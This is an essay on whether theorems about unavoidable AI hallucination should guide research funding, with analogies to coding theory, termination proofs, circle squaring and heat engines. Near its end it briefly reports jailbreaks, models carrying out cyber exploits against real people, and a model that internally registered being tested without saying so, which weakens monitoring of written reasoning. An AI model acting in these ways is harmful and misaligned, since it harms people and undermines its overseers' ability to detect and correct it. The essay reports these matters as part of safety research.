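| Best possible code for long messages | About 2 | As rare as the sender likes |

Sending a million-bit file with 23 copies of each bit takes 23 million transmissions and still leaves a 37% chance of at least one error. Shannon's theorem implies that a better code could deliver the file correctly, with near certainty, in about two million transmissions. Research on codes was worth funding because it could close this gap.

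The proof shows that codes chosen at random are good enough on average, but such codes are impractical because a receiver would have to compare the incoming signal with an enormous number of possible messages. Robert Gallager devised a family of codes with a practical decoding method in the early 1960s, but engineers largely neglected them until the 1990s. In that decade, engineers built codes that came close to capacity.

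The theorem also showed which projects to reject. At 0.75 bits per transmission, every code leaves at least about 5% of the bits wrong, no matter how much anyone spends designing it.

The comparison with language models fails because the sender knows the message and can add redundancy to protect it, whereas a model that never saw a birthday in its training data has received no message to decode. The noise on the line also affects each copy of the message independently, but a model may give the same wrong answer every time, so a majority vote among its answers may not help.

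### Proving that programs stop

Turing's theorem about the halting problem discouraged work on a tool that programmers would like to have, one that can prove in advance that a program will not get stuck in an endless loop. A columnist in Communications of the ACM, a magazine for computer scientists, recalled that unsolvability had seemed "an insurmountable wall" to a new graduate student.

The theorem still allows a tool that is never wrong but sometimes answers "unknown". Developers have to judge such a tool by how often it gives that answer.

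In 1949 Turing himself described the basic method for proving that a program stops, which is to find a quantity that falls at every step and cannot fall forever. For a loop that subtracts 1 from x until it reaches zero, that quantity is x. A second loop either lowers y by 1 on each pass, or lowers x by 1 and resets y to any number. It stops when x or y reaches zero. No single whole-number quantity is guaranteed to fall on every pass, because the new value of y can be as large as you like. But after any number of passes, x or y is lower than it was before them.

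*Termination Proofs for Systems Code* (Cook, Podelski and Rybalchenko, 2006) describes Microsoft's Terminator, which builds arguments of this second kind. Terminator starts with a set of candidate quantities, searches for a stretch of the program's execution in which none of them falls, and uses any such stretch to find another quantity to add. It has to consider stretches of every length, because a loop could lower x while raising y on one pass, do the reverse on the next, and run forever even though one of them falls on each pass.

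Cook and colleagues tested Terminator on 23 Windows device drivers, the programs through which the operating system controls hardware. The largest had 35,000 lines. Terminator completed its proofs for seven drivers without any warnings and issued 73 warnings of possible endless loops for the other 16. Microsoft's developers confirmed that eight were real bugs, and the other 65 were false alarms. The drivers contained 672 points that needed a termination argument, so there was about one warning for every nine points. The analysis took between five seconds and 44 hours per driver.

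One of the bugs was in a serial port driver that requested data from another driver in a loop until it had enough. If the other driver reported success but delivered nothing, the loop never ended. Terminator found a path of 2,531 steps that led into this loop.

Most of the false alarms came from loops that work through a linked list, a chain of records in which each one points to the next, because Terminator could not reason well about the length of such chains. Others came from operations on individual bits. Cook and colleagues expected better analysis to remove many of these failures, so Turing's theorem did not make those failures unavoidable. Later tools report "unknown" in some cases where the 2006 version gave a false alarm.

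This is an encouraging precedent for systems that abstain, but Terminator has an advantage over a chatbot. Hurd, in *Proof Pearl*, formalised its analysis in logic and verified that whenever the analysis succeeds, the program must terminate. A user can therefore trust a positive result, and when the analysis fails, a developer loses some time on a false alarm. A language model can also write a proof for a separate program to check, but no such check exists for most of its statements about people and events. The text of a question about someone's birthday also doesn't determine the date, whereas a program's text and the rules of its language do determine whether it stops on a given input.

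### The Paris Academy in 1775

Squaring a circle means constructing, with only a ruler and compass, a square of exactly the same area. For a circle of radius 1, the square's side must be √π. On 3 May 1775, the Academy decided to stop accepting or examining papers on the problem. According to the minutes, members also considered refusing papers on a few similar subjects, but the resolution names only circle squaring. Jacob (2005) writes in *Interdire la quadrature du cercle à l'Académie*, a history of the decision, that the ban also covered perpetual motion and the trisection of the angle.

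The Academy had no proof that squaring the circle was impossible. Johann Heinrich Lambert had shown in the 1760s that π is irrational, but that was not enough, because a ruler and compass can construct some irrational lengths, such as √2. Ferdinand Lindemann completed the proof in 1882, more than a century after the ban.

The immediate cause was a paper by La Frainaye, a servant of the Duke of Orléans, which gave π as 256/81. He had defined the square root of a number as one-eighth of that number, which is correct for no positive number except 64. The Academy had received more than 300 papers on the subject since 1686, and it complained in its minutes that examining them took a great deal of time and produced nothing.

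The published explanation gave four reasons. The first was mathematical. James Gregory and Isaac Newton had argued that no general method could give the exact area of an arbitrary sector of a circle, which suggested that the whole circle could not be squared either. The others were practical:

- In 70 years, the Academy had found that pointing out mistakes did not change the authors' minds.
- A false rumour of large government rewards was attracting new attempts.
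- The obsession had ruined families.

Jacob thinks the last reason is exaggerated, since only about ten of the roughly 150 authors behaved unreasonably. One of the ten was Jacques Mathulon, a Lyon doctor who promised nearly 3,000 gold coins to anyone who could prove him wrong. A member of the Academy did, and Mathulon paid only after a court ordered him to.

The Academy stopped mainly because reading the papers took time and had never produced a benefit. It was right to stop, but a long record of failure would have been poor evidence against automatic termination proofs, which also looked hopeless for decades. The ban was safer because it was narrow. The Academy refused claims to an exact solution, and it began its explanation by describing the value of approximations.

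Those approximations were already very good. Archimedes had used polygons inside and outside a circle to show that π lies between 3 10/71 and 3 1/7. According to a story Jacob repeats, Adriaan Metius found the fraction 355/113 while refuting someone's false solution. If you calculate the Earth's circumference from its diameter, La Frainaye's value is off by about 240 kilometres, Archimedes' upper limit by 16 kilometres, and 355/113 by about 3.4 metres.

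With Archimedes' method, you can also predict how much work a smaller error will take, because each doubling of the number of sides cuts the error to about a quarter. Nobody has a comparable rule for hallucinations that works across models and kinds of questions, so a developer can know that an error rate can approach zero without knowing how much work the next reduction will take.

### A limit that engineers can use

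Perpetual motion differs from circle squaring because even getting close is impossible. Conservation of energy rules out a machine that returns 1% more energy than it takes in, just as it rules out one that returns twice as much. A well-made wheel may spin for a long time, but it slows down as soon as it has to do useful work.

Physicists established these limits only after the Academy's decision. In 1824, the French engineer Sadi Carnot argued that no engine working between two given temperatures can do better than an ideal reversible one, since a better engine could drive a perpetual motion machine. In modern terms, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

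1 − T_cold/T_hot

with both temperatures measured from absolute zero. An engine that takes in heat at 100 °C and releases it at 30 °C can convert at most 19% of the heat. If it takes in heat at 600 °C, the limit rises to 65%. The formula therefore lets engineers see how much room is left in a design, and it also shows that they can raise the limit by using hotter steam.

The 18.9% floor from Kalai and colleagues' theorem in the earlier birthday example is similar in this respect. A developer can lower it by finding data with a lower singleton rate, or avoid it by letting the model abstain. But the birthday bound applies only to models that stay close to calibrated, while Carnot's limit applies to every engine running between the two temperatures, so an engineer cannot avoid it by changing the engine's design.

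### Two questions to ask about a proof

These cases suggest two questions for someone deciding whether to continue. Does the proof rule out close approximations, or only the exact goal? Does it give a number to compare with present performance?

| Exact goal | Can anyone get close? | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| No errors on a line that flips 10% of bits | Yes, below capacity | 0.53 bits per transmission |
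| A right answer about whether any program stops | For many real programs, if "unknown" is allowed | None |
| A square with exactly the area of a circle | Yes, to any precision | None |
| An engine that turns all its heat into work | Only up to Carnot's limit | 65% between 600 °C and 30 °C |
| A language model that is right on every input | The diagonal theorems do not rule it out | None |
| A calibrated model that always gives a birthday and is never wrong | Not below the floor | 18.9% errors in the example above |

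A proof that rules out only perfection is a good reason to reject proposals that promise it, but not proposals to reduce errors. Suzuki and colleagues drew a similar lesson from Shannon's work on compression. A numerical limit can justify ending efforts to improve if its assumptions hold and current performance is already close to it.

For the noisy line, the zero-error proof by itself would have been a poor guide. It applies equally to a nearly perfect line and a bad one, and engineers needed the separate capacity theorem to learn how much they could still gain. A positive answer to the first question doesn't make a project worthwhile either. For example, mathematicians can always calculate more digits of π, but a surveyor has no use for them.

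## What should the theorems change in research funding?

A surveyor has no use for more digits of π because the remaining error costs nothing. Hallucinations do cost something, so a funder has to estimate how much harm a project to reduce them would prevent. A simple estimate of the project's value over one year is

N × h × (r₀ − r₁) − C

Here N is the number of answers people rely on in that year, h is the average harm from a wrong answer, r₀ is the error rate without the project, r₁ is the expected error rate with it, and C is the cost.

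Suppose a chatbot answers 10 million tax questions a year, and a wrong answer costs the user $2 on average, mostly in wasted time. A project that lowers the error rate from 5% to 4% prevents 100,000 errors and saves users $200,000 a year. If the project costs $150,000, the savings cover its cost in nine months. If it has only a one-in-four chance of working, the expected saving is $50,000 a year, which would take three years to cover the cost.

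The formula doesn't contain a floor. The fall from 5% to 4% is worth the same whether the lowest attainable rate is zero or 1%, because the same 100,000 people avoid a wrong answer. What the floor changes is how much anyone could gain afterwards:

| Floor | Saving from this project | Most that later projects could add |
|---|---|---|
| None | $200,000 a year | $800,000 a year |
| 1% | $200,000 a year | $600,000 a year |
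| 3.9% | $200,000 a year | $20,000 a year |
| 4.5% | At most $100,000 a year | Nothing |

A floor on the error rate can also change how much improvement a funder should expect. If past projects have each removed about a fifth of the reducible error, the next one should lower a 5% error rate to 4% if there is no floor, but only to 4.2% if the floor is 1%. A funder who has already measured the drop in a trial doesn't need this correction.

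The formula counts only wrong answers. Teaching a model to abstain also loses some right answers, and the funder has to subtract their value. In the experiment by Kalai and colleagues, comparing two answers cut GPT-5's wrong answers by 30 percentage points and its right answers by 7. Leaving aside the extra computing, that is worthwhile if the harm from a wrong answer is at least a quarter of the benefit from a right one. When Mohamadi and colleagues raised the training penalty from 1 to 10, their model's wrong answers fell by another 3.5 points, but its right answers fell by about 25. That is worthwhile only if the harm from a wrong answer is about seven times the benefit from a right one, which could be true for drug doses but hardly for film trivia.

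### A task with a hundred steps

Harm isn't always proportional to the error rate. Suppose an agent carries out a task of 100 steps, and a single wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent and the error rate per step is r, the share of spoiled runs is

1 − (1 − r)¹⁰⁰

With a 1% error rate per step, about 63% of runs fail. With 0.1%, about 10% do.

| Error rate per step | Runs without an error |
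|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% |
| 4% | 1.7% |
| 1% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 90% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

The fall from 5% to 4%, which was worth $200,000 a year to the tax chatbot's users, keeps only about one more run in 100 from failing here. The fall from 1% to 0.1%, though slightly smaller in percentage points, keeps 54 more in 100 from failing.

In this case a 1% floor on the error rate would matter a great deal, because no amount of work on the model could get more than 37% of runs right. A company that needs 90% of runs to be right would gain nothing from a project that reduced the error rate to that floor, unless something else caught the remaining mistakes.

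Even when a theorem sets a minimum error rate for a model, the system that uses the model can often have a lower one, because something outside the model can catch some of its errors. Suppose a model gets 1% of its steps wrong in a run of 100 steps. A separate program checks each step, catching 90% of the errors and mistakenly flagging 2% of the correct steps. If a person reviews the flagged steps and corrects the errors, the error rate falls to 0.1%, and the person reviews about three steps per run instead of 100.

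A checker has to make different mistakes from the model to catch the model's errors. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for and got three different wrong answers. A program that compared the answers could have flagged the problem without knowing the right one. It would have missed the problem if all three models had given the same wrong answer.

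The calculation is too pessimistic if errors cluster in a few runs or if the agent corrects its mistakes. If the share of successful runs has been measured, a funder should ask for it, because the error rate per step may predict it poorly.

### Which projects do the theorems favour?

Santosh Vempala, a co-author of both calibration papers, says in Georgia Tech's *The Mathematics of AI Safety* (2026) that hallucinations are inevitable because models learn from limited data. He adds that researchers need to determine how much is unavoidable and how much comes from their choice of priorities. The theorems can help because they concern different causes of error, and each cause calls for different work.

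The computability proofs are a reason to fund work on restricted domains, especially those where a program can check the answers. A system in such a domain can withhold any answer that fails the check, and its developers can work on increasing the share of questions it answers. The proofs matter less elsewhere. Suzuki and colleagues point out that computers are useful for practical functions even though there are infinitely many functions they can't calculate. They add that no simulation can rebut a theorem about uncomputable functions. So money for experiments is better spent on measuring how often models fail on the questions people ask.

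For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the calibration bounds suggest either post-training a model to abstain or changing how often the facts appear in its training data. Abstention is the better first investment wherever users can accept "I don't know", because it removes the lower bound on hallucinations altogether. Changing the data is more useful where users need the answer.

The evidence from Miao and Kearns's small models is too limited to justify rebuilding a large training set. A cheaper grant could first test the idea on a bigger model that has to answer questions. Counting the singletons would cost even less and would show whether the bound applies to the facts in question.

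Memory limits are a reason for storing facts outside the model, where a complete list takes little space. If one in every billion possible facts is real, as with Guo and Li's identity numbers, a list of a billion facts would fit in about 4 gigabytes, less than a cheap memory stick holds. Funding should go to the harder problems of finding the right record and reporting it correctly.

Scoring rules affect the value of all this work, because a method saves nothing unless developers use it, and accuracy scores discourage them from using it. Suppose ten methods could each save $1 million a year, and each has a 10% chance of adoption. The expected saving is $1 million a year. If new scoring rules raised the chance to 30%, the expected saving would rise to $3 million a year without any new methods.

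One laboratory can't easily make this change alone while its rivals' models keep guessing. Vempala calls the problem "industry-wide", which is a reason to reform the main benchmarks all laboratories share.

The research is cheap by the standards of the field. The *Nature* experiment cost $2,778.56. Reforming an established benchmark would cost more, since somebody has to persuade its maintainers, rewrite the instructions and check the grading. Many benchmarks use language models as graders. Kalai and colleagues note that these sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, and such answers would escape a new penalty for errors.

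A funder could test whether developers would respond by starting with one or two widely used benchmarks and seeing whether the next models abstain more sensibly. There is already some sign of interest, since Kalai and colleagues cite Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, its published report on that model, as a source for the net score.

If a floor applies and is above the error rate users need, the remaining options are to catch the errors or limit the damage they do. That calls for checkers, human review and restrictions on what a system may do without approval.

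### Accept some errors and fund safeguards?

Yona and colleagues make the best case for accepting some errors. They think it is more feasible to have a model express its uncertainty than to eliminate its errors, because a model can in principle report how unsure it is without knowing what is true. They compare such a model to a doctor, who earns patients' trust by distinguishing a diagnosis from a hypothesis rather than by knowing everything.

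Their paper shows the theorems influencing a research agenda. It cites Xu, Banerjee, Kalai and Vempala, and others under the heading "The Theoretical Ceiling", and then proposes a "pragmatic adjustment" to the goal of the field. The proposal is supported by the measured overlap between models' confidence in right and wrong answers, and by results such as those of Joglekar and colleagues, rather than by those proofs. Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess to misbehaviour. The models learned to admit intentional violations of safety rules, but this did not carry over to hallucinations. Yona and colleagues conclude that a model can't report errors that it doesn't represent internally. Unlike the theorems, these results might change with better training.

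Safeguards also work against errors whose cause nobody understands, but they cost money every time someone uses the system. Suppose the tax chatbot sends one answer in 20 to a person for review, at $3 per review. The reviews would cost $1.5 million a year, which is more than the $1 million that all the chatbot's errors cost. If a wrong answer cost $200 instead of $2, the errors would cost $100 million, and the reviews would pay for themselves by preventing 1.5% of them. Human review therefore suits expensive errors, while a warning or a link to a source may be all that is worth paying for when errors are cheap.

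### Fund lower error rates?

A developer who improves a model pays for most of the work once, and every user benefits. This is the main economic advantage of reducing hallucinations over adding safeguards, and it grows with the number of users. The scientific case for reduction comes from Suzuki and colleagues, who attribute practical failures to data and algorithms, both of which people can improve.

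Measurements are also somewhat encouraging. Google's models already give far fewer wrong answers than they used to, and there is no known lower limit on the rate of simple mistakes such as miscounting mugs.

A method that halves errors in a small model may do nothing for a large one, and this difficulty in forecasting results is a good reason to fund work in stages. A funder can pay for a trial, measure the change in right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and then decide whether to grant the larger sum.

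### Fund a different architecture?

Ackermann and Emanuilov think that transformers themselves are the problem. There is a theorem that can support spending on new designs, although it doesn't single out transformers. For questions with at least C possible answers, exactly one of them right, and no option to abstain, Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt(G)

where opt(G) is the lowest error rate that any judge built from a given family of models can achieve when it has to tell valid answers from invalid ones. If every model in the family is bad at this, no amount of training will help.

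The earlier trigram example is a case of this. It has two possible answers, and no trigram model can classify them better than chance, so opt(G) is one half and the minimum error rate is 2 × ½ × ½, or 50%. A longer context removes the obstacle, but the amount of data an n-gram model needs grows exponentially with the length of the context. A new architecture was therefore a good investment. Transformers can use words from much further back without a separate count for every possible sequence.

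Someone who proposes a successor to the transformer should be able to say which lower limit on errors it would escape. A new architecture wouldn't escape the diagonal theorem or the bound for missing birthdays, since neither depends on the architecture. It might fix weaknesses in how models represent text or store facts, but it would still have to compete with cheaper repairs, such as step-by-step reasoning for counting letters or a database for references.

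### Treat rare disasters separately?

An average can hide the errors that matter most. It is safer to add up the harm from each kind of error:

N × (r₁h₁ + r₂h₂ + …)

where r₁ and h₁ are now the rate and harm of one kind, r₂ and h₂ those of the next, and so on. Suppose that, besides its ordinary mistakes, the tax chatbot gives one answer in a million that costs a business $1 million. The ordinary mistakes cost $1 million a year in total, and these ten disasters cost $10 million. Halving the number of disasters would save $5 million, 25 times as much as lowering the ordinary error rate from 5% to 4%. Yet it would change the overall error rate by only 0.00005 percentage points, which no benchmark of a few thousand questions could detect.

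Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that people keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical applications because nobody can fully limit how it behaves, and a few mistakes could do great harm. He also discusses jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into giving out dangerous information. A huge number are possible, and developers can discover them only by testing prompts. The theorems don't help find them, so a funder who worries about attackers should pay people to search for jailbreaks.

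Containment can reduce the harm from errors without lowering the error rate. Suppose a firm requires a second approval for any payment above $10,000, and the approver always stops the bad ones. No mistaken payment can then cost the firm more than $10,000, so ten a year cost at most $100,000, compared with $10 million if each were for $1 million. So a proved minimum error rate, if one applies, strengthens the case for work on containment without weakening the case for finding and removing particular failures.

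The harm from disasters is much harder to estimate than the harm from wasted time, and a made-up probability can justify almost any grant. A funder should check whether it would make the same decision if the probability were ten times lower. In this example it might not, because the disasters would then cost $1 million a year, the same as the ordinary mistakes.

### What would laboratories pay for anyway?

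In the formula, r₀ is the rate without the project, which may be lower than today's. If a company would reach 4% on its own a year later, a grant that reaches 4% now produces one year of benefit, worth $200,000 for the tax chatbot. If nobody else would do the work for five years, the grant produces $1 million in benefit.

Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, considers this question when it compares projects. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, places people with the funder's technical team. According to MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, they assess a project's importance, neglectedness and tractability. Applied to hallucination research, importance depends mostly on how often a model is used and how much harm each error does. Neglectedness depends on what others would achieve without the grant, and tractability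 on how far the error rate would fall for the money. An impossibility theorem is directly relevant only to tractability.

Laboratories have obvious commercial reasons to pay for more knowledgeable models and better search tools, because customers notice the difference. Their commercial reasons to pay for abstention are less clear. Yona and colleagues say that providers are often unwilling to give up right answers to avoid errors. But Google released Gemini 4 Argon, which did give up right answers to avoid errors. A charity that pays for general work on making leading chatbots abstain may therefore be funding work that the developers would do anyway.

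Public or charitable money has a stronger case where the benefits go to people who don't pay the laboratory:

- Shared benchmarks help all developers, including rivals. An independent owner would also be more credible, since each laboratory has an interest in rules that favour its own models.
- Testing the calibration floor on real models would require open training data.
- Studies of harm to third parties, such as a litigant whose opponent cites an invented case, may bring a laboratory more embarrassment than revenue.
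- Languages and professions with few paying customers may wait a long time for commercial improvements.

Existing calls for proposals are broad enough to cover some of this work. In *A Call for AI Safety Research*, Open Philanthropy planned to spend roughly $40 million over five months on anything from credits for using commercial models to seed funding for new organisations. Schmidt Sciences, another philanthropic funder, offered grants of either up to $1 million or from $1 million to more than $5 million for projects lasting one to three years. Its call covered research on understanding, predicting and controlling the risks of the most advanced AI systems, according to *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)*. A $1 million grant would cover the running costs of the *Nature* experiment about 360 times.

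In 2026, Coefficient Giving opened a call for projects to help advances in AI improve health and wellbeing, particularly in low- and middle-income countries. It expected to spend $10 million to $30 million. According to Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026), the money was not for developing new AI tools or models for specific health outcomes, so building a more accurate medical chatbot would have been a poor fit. A study of how much wrong answers harm patients in those countries looks closer to the aim, and it would supply the number that the funding formula most often lacks.

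These aims all make sense whether or not the hallucination rate has a floor. An applicant who relies on a floor should still give its size, the assumptions behind it and the present error rate on the same questions. Without this information, a reviewer can't tell whether the floor is close enough to the present rate to affect the funding decision.

### Stopping because a problem is hard

Research teams often change direction without any impossibility proof. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside language models, had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, it announced that it was concentrating more on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*).

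A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to obtain, and other work had become more urgent. Anthropic needed to investigate cases in which its models had behaved badly, including cyber exploits against real people and systems. Newer models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the written text may miss more. The team changed its plans based on these judgements and did not need a proof that full understanding is impossible.

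Partial methods had meanwhile become useful. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool made of two language models. One turns a list of numbers from inside a model into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate recovery. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, the tool revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test internally but did not mention this in its output. Lindsey says that tools that translate a model's internal activity into text are now the basis of monitors in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

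Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where the team has a comparative advantage and can measure its progress. Such work could eventually help models to recognise their own errors. However, Yona and colleagues report that probes, simple programs trained to detect truthfulness from a model's internal numbers, have often failed on new kinds of questions.

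Other researchers think it is too early to give up on the larger goal. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* argues that researchers are finding simpler and more faithful descriptions of how networks work, and that these make it much easier to tell what a network is doing. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, goes further and questions whether the problem was ever as hard as it looked. Researchers had found neurons that seemed to combine unrelated things, such as one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Many concluded that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, and that nobody could understand the neurons without first untangling them.

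Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to flaws in the design of InceptionV1, an early image model, and to weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data. He calls his wider conclusion a working hypothesis, and it may not hold for whole language models. But if he is right, many researchers mistook a fixable problem for a basic property of neural networks.

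New evidence can't overturn a valid theorem, although it can show that the theorem's assumptions don't apply. But a judgement that a problem is too difficult can go out of date within a year or two, so a funder who stops supporting a line of research for that reason should write down what result would justify starting again, and keep enough money in the area for someone to find it.
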